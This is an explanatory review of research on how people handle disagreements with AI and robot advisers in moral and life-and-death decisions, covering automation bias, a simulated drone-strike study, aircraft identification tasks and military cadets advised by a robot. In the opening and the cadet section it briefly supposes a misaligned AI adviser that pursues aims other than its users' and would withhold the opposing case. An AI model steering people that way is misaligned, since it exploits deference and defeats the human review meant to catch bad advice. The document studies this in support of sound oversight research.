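# How people resolve disagreements with automated advisers when the stakes are moral

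## How disagreements with an automated adviser are studied

An automated adviser is a program, robot or chatbot that recommends a choice but leaves the decision to a person. People now consult such advisers when they set bail, screen reports of child abuse, choose job candidates or wonder how to treat a friend. Researchers study whether people who disagree with an adviser switch to its recommendation, keep their own view or ignore the advice. This matters because institutions often rely on a human reviewer to catch a machine's bad recommendations. In most experiments, the bad recommendations were random or mistaken. Few researchers have tested misaligned advice, meaning advice from an AI system that serves aims other than those of the people relying on it.

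Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. The doctor would give it to the younger patient, who stands to gain more years of life, but a computer program recommends the older one, who has waited longer. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave people dilemmas about kidney allocation in a randomised experiment. Some participants got no recommendation, some got recommendations from an AI with values similar to their own, and others got recommendations from an AI with dissimilar values. The dissimilar AI had the larger overall effect on decisions. An adviser with different values probably disagrees more often, and so has more chances to change a decision. A good study therefore measures how often people disagree with an adviser separately from what they do when they disagree.

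### Initial judgement, advice, final judgement

The standard design, called the judge-advisor system, comes from research on advice between humans. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, uses a simple version of it. A participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes/no prediction about that person (the initial judgement), and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with an explanation, and the participant has to identify the features the AI highlighted, to show that they read it. Finally, the participant predicts again and rates their confidence again. Because the same person answers before and after seeing the advice, the researchers can tell which trials involved a disagreement and how it ended.

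For yes/no choices the natural measure is the reversal rate: the share of disagreements in which the person abandons the initial judgement for the adviser's choice. If someone decides 50 cases, the adviser disagrees on 20 of them and the person switches on 8 of those, the reversal rate is 8/20, or 40%. The 30 cases of agreement do not enter into it. (Some people also change their answer when an experimenter merely asks twice, so a careful study counts the changes that follow agreement, or no advice at all, and compares.)

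For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first guess to the advice that a participant moves. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds and then moved to 152 would have a weight of advice of (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 0.45, which was the average among those who thought the advice came from an algorithm. The average was 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people, which would have moved the same participant only to 149.

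A weight of 0 means that the person kept their initial guess, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the advice. The weight is undefined when the initial guess equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Some people overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives weights above 1 or below 0. Logg and colleagues, like others before them, set these to 1 and 0 respectively. An average weight can also mislead, because 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the participants adopted the advice and the other half ignored it. When a yes/no choice is coded as 0 and 1, every disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, so the average weight over the disagreements is the reversal rate.

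Neither number shows why a person switched or stayed. Someone who switches may have found the adviser's reasons convincing, or may have shown deference, which is adopting a recommendation because the adviser made it rather than because of its reasons. Someone who stays may have shown resistance, which is considering the recommendation and rejecting it, or may have ignored the advice and decided as if there were none. Logg and colleagues describe a weight of zero as ignoring advice, but a person who thought hard about the advice and then rejected it also scores zero. To tell these cases apart, researchers need further evidence, such as changes in confidence, time spent, a check that people read the advice, or a comparison with the same advice given without reasons. If people switch just as often without the reasons, the reasons probably didn't cause them to switch.

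### Showing the advice first

Many studies of moral advice skip the initial judgement and compare the answers of groups shown different advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, had participants read a chatbot's advice before judging whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. This is a sacrificial dilemma, an invented case in which harming one person would save several. Among participants who read a reasoned argument from ChatGPT for pushing the stranger, 70% thought it was right, compared with 27% of those who read a reasoned argument against it.

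Because participants were randomly assigned the advice they read, the gap of 43 percentage points is good evidence that the advice affected their answers. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 43 in every 100 people would have given whichever answer they were advised to give, and the true share is higher if some would have answered against the advice. The comparison does not show who these people were. It also does not show whether any given participant would have disagreed with the chatbot beforehand, since a person who read "push" and answered "push" may already have thought so.

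Comparing people who receive advice with a control group that receives none can show whether the advice shifted a group's answers on average, but not how many individuals changed theirs. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put 18 sacrificial dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. In two of the groups, participants heard a synthetic voice answer each dilemma before they answered it themselves. They believed the voice belonged to an autonomous AI, but a member of the research team was playing recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the recorded answer went against prevailing moral norms. The researchers measured conformity against the answers of a control group that heard no advice.

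Showing the advice first avoids two pressures that can arise once people have recorded an answer. They may defend it to stay consistent, or change it because they guess the experimenter wants them to, and it is hard to know which pressure is stronger. The advice-first design is also often closer to practice. A judge who opens a file that already contains a risk score has no recorded initial judgement, and perhaps never forms one.

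### Disagreements about facts and about values

In the kidney case, the doctor and the program might differ about how long the younger patient will live, which is a factual disagreement. Or they might agree on every prognosis but differ about whether extra years should count for more than time on the waiting list. This is a value disagreement, because they agree on the facts but differ about what ought to be done. Either kind can have moral stakes. The question in the drone experiments in the next section, for example, is factual, but lives would depend on the answer.

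Only factual disagreements have answers that an experimenter can score. Scoring makes it possible to measure discernment, which is following good advice more often than bad advice. Suppose an adviser contradicts a doctor on 40 scans and is right about 20 of them. The doctor switches on 12 of the 20 scans where the adviser is right (60%) and on 9 of the 20 where it is wrong (45%). The overall reversal rate is 21/40, or about 53%, but this doesn't show whether the doctor follows good advice more often than bad. The difference between 60% and 45% shows some discernment, though the doctor still gives up a correct judgement in nearly half of the cases where the adviser is wrong.

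Researchers have no such answer key for value disagreements. Even if moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers hold, an experimenter would need answers that participants and readers accept. Krügel and colleagues treat moral dilemmas as insoluble by definition. Either way, researchers can measure how much the advice influenced people, but not how often it misled them. In numerical estimation, a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer should generally move halfway toward it, a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30–35% of the way, so they listen too little. Researchers have no comparable benchmark for advice on whether to push the stranger.

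Some researchers score advice against the person's own values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and built three AI advisers around each person's answers. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured, but for reasons the person did not share. The second argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its reasons and its recommendation. When asked which adviser they would consult across eight everyday dilemmas, participants most often chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option (40% of choices).

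People can accept an adviser's reasons but reject its verdict, or the reverse, and a count of reversals doesn't separate these cases. The substitute is also flawed, because Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and did not build the advisers around what participants would have chosen. Some of the "opposite" recommendations may therefore have matched what the participant wanted to do.

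### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

The early research dealt almost entirely with factual disagreements, and it produced two findings that seem to contradict each other.

One line of research came out of aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right. They then made the aid fail in two ways.

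The aid did not flag six of the events. Missing a problem because the automation did not flag it is an error of omission. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted. Following such wrong advice is an error of commission. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six directives (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

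Skitka and her collaborators used the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on automated output more than it deserves and to discount contrary evidence. The aid was 94% reliable, but the students put it at about 82%, so the bias did not come from overrating the aid. Across all 100 events, the aided group scored higher, with about 89 correct against 84, according to the NASA report. The published abstract reports that the students without the aid outperformed the others, which is true of the six events the aid did not flag. A mostly reliable adviser can raise average performance and still leave people very prone to error when it fails.

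Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough evidence.

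These experiments did not record an initial judgement, so a student who made a commission error might have read the gauge and then distrusted it, or never looked at it. Skitka raised this problem herself and ran further studies to separate the two explanations. Omission errors are an even greater problem for anyone who hopes that a human reviewer will catch mistakes. When the adviser makes no recommendation, the reviewer has nothing to reject, so the failure cannot be measured by a reversal rate.

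*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the opposite finding for forecasts. Participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do, and a statistical model made forecasts for the same students. Participants first saw feedback on 15 of the model's forecasts, on 15 of their own, on both or on neither. Each then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, with about half their error in one task, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human, clearly so in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Seeing a human make mistakes, often larger ones, did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

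Algorithm aversion came to mean preferring a human's judgement to a machine's even when the machine's is at least as good, and many readers took the paper to show that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues found the reverse when they gave people the same advice and changed only its stated source. People gave the advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm, whether they were guessing body weight, forecasting song charts or even predicting whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected aversion.

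Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, but Logg and colleagues point out that participants in that research who had seen no errors mostly chose the model. The studies also made different comparisons, and overconfidence in one's own judgement affects a choice between a model and oneself but not one between a model and another person. Appreciation was weaker among professional forecasters, which made their forecasts less accurate.

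Later reviews suggest that people have no single attitude toward AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal tailoring. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pools 440 effects from consumer research, found a slight aversion on average (a standardised difference of −0.21) and argues that this aversion is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

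The evidence for automation bias has held up better. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that the bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. In a randomised experiment they cite, 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort or when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Most of the review's examples, such as flying, medical diagnosis and annotation, involve answers that someone can check. One exception is a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help and their own opinions shifted toward the ones it suggested.

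## Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Skitka's students could have caught every wrong directive by looking at the gauges. Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had no such check. They had to recall a symbol they had seen for less than a second, a robot contradicted them at random, and they then decided whether to fire a simulated missile. In most of the disagreements, they gave up their own answer.

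### What the participants did

Participants played the operator of a military drone that flew to 12 destinations, some of which held enemy fighters and others civilians. At each destination, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared one after another for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a checkmark, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde, which meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

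After choosing "enemy" or "civilian", participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then gave its own identification, which contradicted theirs on half of the trials regardless of who was right. Participants identified the target and rated their confidence again. The robot commented on this second choice, repeating its disagreement if they had kept their answer. Participants then fired or withdrew. If they fired, they saw an animation of the site exploding. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had been right.

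The researchers tried hard to make the task feel grave. Beforehand, they showed participants pictures of innocent civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also closed off the easy way out by explaining that enemies left alive would kill civilians too, so nobody could protect the innocent by never firing. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. In interviews and questionnaires afterwards, participants said that they had taken the task seriously. (The online experiment excluded anyone who said otherwise.)

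Holbrook and colleagues ran the task in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates and then online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the first identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
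| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final identifications when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants changed only 1–2% of their answers when the robot agreed, so nearly all the changes were responses to disagreement. The researchers counted a decision about whether to kill as reversed when a participant fired on a site they had first called civilian or spared one they had first called enemy. The robot had spoken twice by then, so participants were under somewhat more pressure when making these decisions than when identifying the sites.

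Random advice is usually wrong when it contradicts someone who is usually right. If a participant gets 72% of a set of yes/no questions right, a robot that contradicts them without regard to the truth is wrong in 72% of the disagreements. Someone who never switched would keep their 72% accuracy, and someone who always switched would end up at 28%. Someone who switched blindly on 58.3% of the disagreements would score

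0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.46

The students in the laboratory scored 54%, so they showed some discernment. They were more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong, presumably because they remembered those images less well.

Blind switching at the online rate would have given an accuracy of about 45%, but actual accuracy was 41%, even though Holbrook and colleagues' regression shows that online participants switched less often when they had been right. These results are hard to reconcile unless first answers were unusually accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed (above 75%, against 65% overall). The online experiment is therefore weaker evidence of discernment than the laboratory one. In both experiments, the reversal rate differs from the share of wrong recommendations that became final answers, which takes a further calculation.

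The drop in accuracy also applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 trials, accuracy in the laboratory would have fallen by about nine points rather than 18.

### What made people more or less likely to switch

People were much less confident in the first answers they later abandoned (an average of about 49 in the laboratory and 50 online) than in those they kept despite the robot's disagreement (66 and 67).

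Participants who kept their answer against the robot's advice were on average eight or nine points less confident in it at the second rating. Someone who had ignored the robot would have lost no confidence, so many of these people had probably considered its answer before rejecting it. Among those who switched, confidence did not rise in the laboratory and rose only about four points online. They seem to have deferred to the robot, because it gave no reasons and they adopted its answer while still quite unsure that it was right.

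Participants' confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, even though its advice was random. Participants who had made a mistake became more confident in it if the robot happened to agree.

People who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to switch. The online participants rated how well they and the robot could do this task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). They gave the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85, and those who saw a larger gap in the robot's favour switched more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people switched at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not only to conform or obey. That is reasonable, but participants gave these ratings after the task, and someone who has just followed a robot several times has a motive to call it intelligent.

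The robot's form made little difference. In the laboratory, about half of the students sat across from a life-sized humanoid, and the rest saw the same robot projected at the same height. The researchers found that physical presence had no effect on identifications or decisions to kill. Online, they compared an animated humanoid, a talking machine with cameras but no face or body, and the same machine showing its answers in a text box. People reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text version. Conversation may therefore add about three percentage points, and a humanlike body seems to add nothing more. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's laboratory, reports that people in its later virtual-reality studies were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones,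 but it gives no figures.

Participants were less willing to switch if they had first seen civilians than if they had first seen enemies. This difference was larger in the final decision whether to fire than in the identification (regression coefficients of 0.75 against 0.49 in the laboratory, and 0.85 against 0.45 online). People resisted the robot more when its advice favored killing, even though they had been told that both kinds of error were deadly. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people making real decisions may also be less susceptible to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to refrain.

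### Was it overtrust?

Holbrook and colleagues describe their participants as "dramatically disposed to overtrust and defer to unreliable AI". The outcome makes this hard to dispute, because the robot's answers contained no information and people did worse by following them. But whether participants trusted the robot too much also depends on how reliable they had reason to believe it was.

Suppose a participant thinks that they are right 70% of the time and that the robot is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. After a disagreement, the chance that the participant's own answer is correct is

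(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

so they should switch. The same is true whenever a person thinks the robot is more likely than they are to be right about the case at hand. The online participants did think the robot was better at the task, so on their own beliefs it made sense to switch on most trials and to hold firm on the few where they remembered the symbol well. That is roughly what they did. Their mistake was to think that the robot was better in the first place. Skitka's students made a different mistake, since they underrated their aid and still followed it when it was wrong.

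Holbrook's participants had some reason to trust the robot. It had called itself fallible, but it had also said that its programming was for this kind of imagery. It turned toward the pictures as if it were watching them, and it agreed with the participant on the only practice trial. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people might have inferred from the many disagreements that the robot was faulty, but the disagreements are weaker evidence of this than they seem. If mistakes are independent, a robot that is right 90% of the time would contradict a participant who is right 72% of the time on an average of about four of the 12 trials, and on six or more about one time in six. A participant who noticed that six was a lot could also just as easily have concluded that they were the one guessing.

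So I would not call most of this switching irrational, if "irrational" means acting against one's own evidence.

People went wrong because of what they believed about the robot, and the experimenters had encouraged that belief. This doesn't make human review much more reassuring, because reviewers at work are often in the same position. Their employer has installed the system and vouched for it, and it may take months to find out which decisions were wrong, if anyone ever does.

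Holbrook and colleagues suggest two remedies that have reduced overreliance elsewhere, making people deliberate before they see the AI's answer and showing that answer only on request. Their results cast doubt on the first remedy. Participants had unlimited time with the final image and committed to an answer and rated it before the robot spoke, but most still gave that answer up.

### How far the rates carry over

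The researchers pilot-tested the images so that people would be unsure enough to have a reason to change their answer but sure enough to have a reason to keep it. Easier images would almost certainly have produced fewer reversals, so the 58% and 67% figures partly reflect how hard the images were. The participants were not soldiers or police officers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real targeting. The question was also purely factual, whereas cadets who faced value questions in *Robots in the moral loop* often doubted that a computer could understand morality at all.

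In a very different task, far fewer people accepted bad advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people judged how likely someone was to be guilty, and only 25 of them (16.7%) accepted the AI's assessment on the trial where it was wrong. This measure was stricter, since it counted only people who confirmed the AI's assessment or ended on exactly the same probability of guilt, not those who moved most of the way toward it.

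A more serious gap is that Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison. People who are half guessing might defer just as often to a human partner who sounds competent. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives some reason to suspect this, because an adviser can evidently sway people without the label "AI". In one of its experiments, 50 people worked with an AI that they believed was another person, and their measured bias still rose from 50.5% in the first block of trials to 55.3% in the last.

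### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

An older experiment is often cited as evidence that people follow robots into danger. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant in an ordinary task and then staged a fire. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, though half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

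In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. In some cases it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

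The team also tried more obvious failures, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. Some people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another test, the robot pointed six people toward a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. According to The Daily Dot, two of them went in and two others stayed with the robot instead of leaving.

The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In the drone study, by contrast, people seem to have switched because they thought the robot was good at the task. A simpler possibility is that some volunteers in the evacuation study suspected the smoke was fake and so had little to lose by following the robot. Wagner (2021), who worked on both studies, notes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* how hard it is to stage a convincing emergency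 for people who know they are in an experiment.

People obeyed robots much less in later virtual evacuations. Wagner reports that 75% of participants followed a robot that offered to lead them to an exit, if it had made no mistakes and nobody was running the other way. This fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, to 45% if a crowd was fleeing the other way, and to less than 12% if both were true. When the robot only pointed the way to another robot, no more than 27% followed in any condition. The drone participants had neither a record of the robot's errors nor other people to watch, and these results suggest that either would have reduced their deference.

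Simulations may, however, understate how readily people follow robots in a physical emergency. Wagner says that attempts to confirm simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success, and the 2016 experiment contradicted earlier simulations in which people distrusted a robot that had made mistakes. Holbrook's group has since built virtual fires with heat, smoke and the smell of burning. UC Merced reports that in one of these studies, over half the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

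### Identifying aircraft with a human or an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) included a human adviser, which the drone study lacked. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants could tell the aircraft apart by the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some of these features were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per round.

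After each first answer, participants usually got a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The adviser was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

Participants reversed their choice in 23% of all rounds with a recommendation, including those in which the adviser agreed with them. Because the recommendations were random, about half must have been disagreements, so the reversal rate in disagreements was at most about 46%, lower than either figure from the drone study. Participants in this study had learned from the practice rounds how good they were at the task, and in the easier rounds they could work out the answer from what they saw instead of relying on memory.

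People switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI when the description said the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when it said the adviser was still in testing. As in the drone study, people's belief in their own ability affected how often they switched. With an AI adviser, participants who got every practice round wrong switched in over 25% of rounds, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right.

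Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI changes reliance on it. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single index. The predicted rate of switching to an AI's recommendation was 20% for people at the bottom of the index. It peaked at 25% for people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much and experts know when to question it.

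The curve is only weak evidence for that account. Half of the recommendations were correct, so a lower rate of switching is not in itself better judgement. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly. Participants who had done poorly in practice provide better evidence of discernment. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches corrected a mistake, roughly what blind switching would achieve for someone who was guessing. Among those with the most, nearly 70% of switches did.

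### Cadets on the same task

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the drone study. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

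These percentages include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to reverse, so they are not comparable with the much higher reversal rates in the drone study. A similar problem seems to affect the finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Kahn and colleagues counted about as many rounds as they would have if they had included every easy round with an AI recommendation. If they did, they recorded people who were right from the start and stayed right as having rejected good advice.

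The gap between cadets and civilians is more informative. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, but about equally often for the AI and the human analyst. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they did not test this. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians and were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%. Even if training is the cause, the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", Horowitz told Defense One (2026).

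## Military cadets and a robot adviser they knew

Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments answered factual questions with advice from a system they had met only minutes earlier. At work, people may use the same system for months, and some of their disagreements with it will be about values. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 US military cadets an assistant for three months, then had it advise them on how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. About half of the cadets changed their answer after hearing its advice, and nearly all of them changed it again when the same assistant recommended the opposite.

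### The dilemma and the advice

The cadets were 19 years old on average and took part through a course in military strategy. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them a robot assistant and the other 21 a human one. The robot was a Furhat, a talking head with a projected face, which stood beside the displays in a simulated command centre. Both kinds of assistant gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats.

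After the three months, each cadet faced an invented war with five options.

| Option | Who is sacrificed | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

Cadets first chose an option without advice. Their assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant option 5, and they chose again. Next, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant option 1, and they made a final choice. Both groups read the same text recommendations, sent by a robot in one group and a human in the other.

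Tossell and colleagues call the advice to minimise total deaths utilitarian, meaning it aims at the best total outcome. They call the advice to protect civilians deontological, meaning it respects a rule or duty even when the outcome is worse. They acknowledge that the labels are loose, because both recommendations named an outcome to aim for. Everyone saw the same casualty figures, so the disagreement was about values, and there is no answer key to show which recommendation was bad. The researchers scripted the advice, and the assistant had no hidden aim.

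### How many cadets moved, and how far

After being advised to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer (48.8%), as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (47.6%). The median answer rose from 2 to 3 in both groups. The adviser had asked for 5, so the typical shift went only part of the way. In the drone study, by contrast, everyone who changed their answer adopted the robot's.

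On the other hand, cadets who began at option 5 already agreed with the adviser and had no room to move toward it. About 39% of initial judgements were at one extreme or the other, split almost evenly, so perhaps ten or twelve cadets began there. Leaving them out would raise the share who shifted to nearly 60%. (The test statistics also imply that at least one of the 30 who shifted moved away from the advice.)

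Tossell and colleagues conclude that the robot influenced moral decisions as effectively as the human did. The two rates are close, but the groups were small. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the robot being about 25 percentage points less persuasive to about 27 points more persuasive. The researchers planned to test whether the two effects were equivalent, using a margin of 0.75 points on the five-point scale, but they do not report the result. That margin is wide, since the advice moved the median by only one point.

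### The reasons cadets gave

Cadets explained their choices in writing after each piece of advice, and the researchers sorted the 101 explanations by theme. After the advice to minimise total deaths, 29 cadets mentioned reducing casualties or completing the mission; after the advice to protect civilians, 17 did. The number who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 20 to 35, and the number who wrote that soldiers accept the risks of war and should bear them rose from 9 to 18.

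Many of those who held firm had clearly considered the adviser's argument. They agreed that killing civilians would lower the total number of deaths but still refused, because civilians were innocent and soldiers had signed up to fight. Others compromised, including one cadet who took the "next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

Several cadets advised by the robot doubted that a machine could judge a moral question. "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness," one wrote. One cadet called the human adviser an idiot, but nobody raised the same doubt about him. The doubts about the robot do not seem to have made it less persuasive overall.

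No more than 8% of explanations included anything like "I was just following the adviser", which Tossell and colleagues take as evidence against unthinking obedience. This evidence is weak because the cadets' explanations tended to match the advice. Cadets wrote about total deaths after reading advice about total deaths, and wrote more about civilians after reading advice about civilians. They may have found those considerations convincing, or they may have deferred to the adviser and then used its terms to justify the choice. At least one cadet seems to have misread the options, claiming that a new answer minimised total deaths while putting the burden on soldiers, when the lowest total on this scale meant killing every civilian and no soldiers.

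### Did the cadets return to their own values?

After the advice to protect civilians, 34 cadets changed their answer, all toward protecting civilians. They included 28 of the 30 who had shifted earlier. Of those 30, 16 (53%) ended at their original answer.

Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people go along with an adviser at first but reassert their own norms when a contrary recommendation prompts them to. They describe it as a protective mechanism and suggest that designers could use it by prompting people to reflect before they decide. If they are right, people would tend to recover from bad moral advice, which is encouraging for human review.

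Some cadets did describe their final choice this way, including one who wrote, "This was my original answer." But the breakdown implied by the published totals fits the account less well.

| Final choice compared with initial judgement | Shifted after the total-deaths advice (30) | Held firm after the total-deaths advice (32) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 16 | 26 |
| More protective of civilians | 13 | 6 |
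| Less protective of civilians | 1 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 62 cadets went past their initial judgement in the direction of the latest advice, and only one ended up on the other side. Cadets who were only reasserting their values would have stopped at their initial judgement. Six of the 19 had not moved after the earlier advice, so their shift could not have been a rebound from it.

Even a cadet who returns exactly to their initial judgement may not have gone back to their own view. Suppose a cadet starts at 2, hears advice to choose 5 and moves to 3. The weight of advice is (3 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.33. The cadet then hears advice to choose 1 and moves halfway, to 2, which is a weight of (2 − 3) / (1 − 3) = 0.5. The cadet has moved partway towards each piece of advice, yet ends at the initial judgement. If another cadet started at 1 and ended there after the same advice, their final choice would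 match the latest advice in full.

The design of the options may also explain some of the movement past the starting point. Options 1 and 2 both result in about 6 million deaths, but option 1 spares more civilians, so anyone who gives civilians even slight priority over soldiers should prefer it. The advice may have drawn attention to this, in which case some cadets who moved from option 2 to option 1 were persuaded by a good reason.

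Reversing the order of the advice would help to separate these explanations. If the assistant argued for civilians first and for the lowest total afterwards, cadets who rebound would return to their starting point, while those who follow the latest advice would go past it toward option 5. Everyone in this study heard the advice in the same order, and the last advice happened to be close to the median initial judgement of 2. The study also lacked a no-advice group like the one Venerina and colleagues used, so it can't show how much answers drift when people face the same question three times.

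The most likely explanation is that the cadets' own values made the advice to protect civilians easier to accept, but the latest advice also moved many of them past where they had started. The prompt that brought them back came from the adviser itself. A misaligned adviser would have no reason to present the opposing case, and these results don't show that cadets would have moved back without it.

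### Trusting a machine's ability and its morals

Cadets advised by the robot doubted its moral understanding but changed their minds about as often as those advised by a human. An earlier drone simulation suggests a possible reason. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) asked 428 people recruited online to make life-and-death decisions with help from a human expert and from an AI. Some had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone, knowing that bystanders might die. The rest chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory.

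In one rescue decision, for example, the options were an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. Multiplying the chance by the number of people gives an expected 28.2, 44.4 and 44.2 lives saved. A cautious person might still choose the first option because it is the most likely to succeed. Each expert recommended the safest option in two decisions and the option with the highest expected number of lives saved in two others, so it never gave clearly bad advice.

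Participants had 30 seconds for each decision and made four with each expert. Half of them chose an option with the expert's recommendation in view, and the other half could veto a choice the expert had already made. Both are forms of human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must approve or may reject a machine's recommendation before it takes effect. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the expert.

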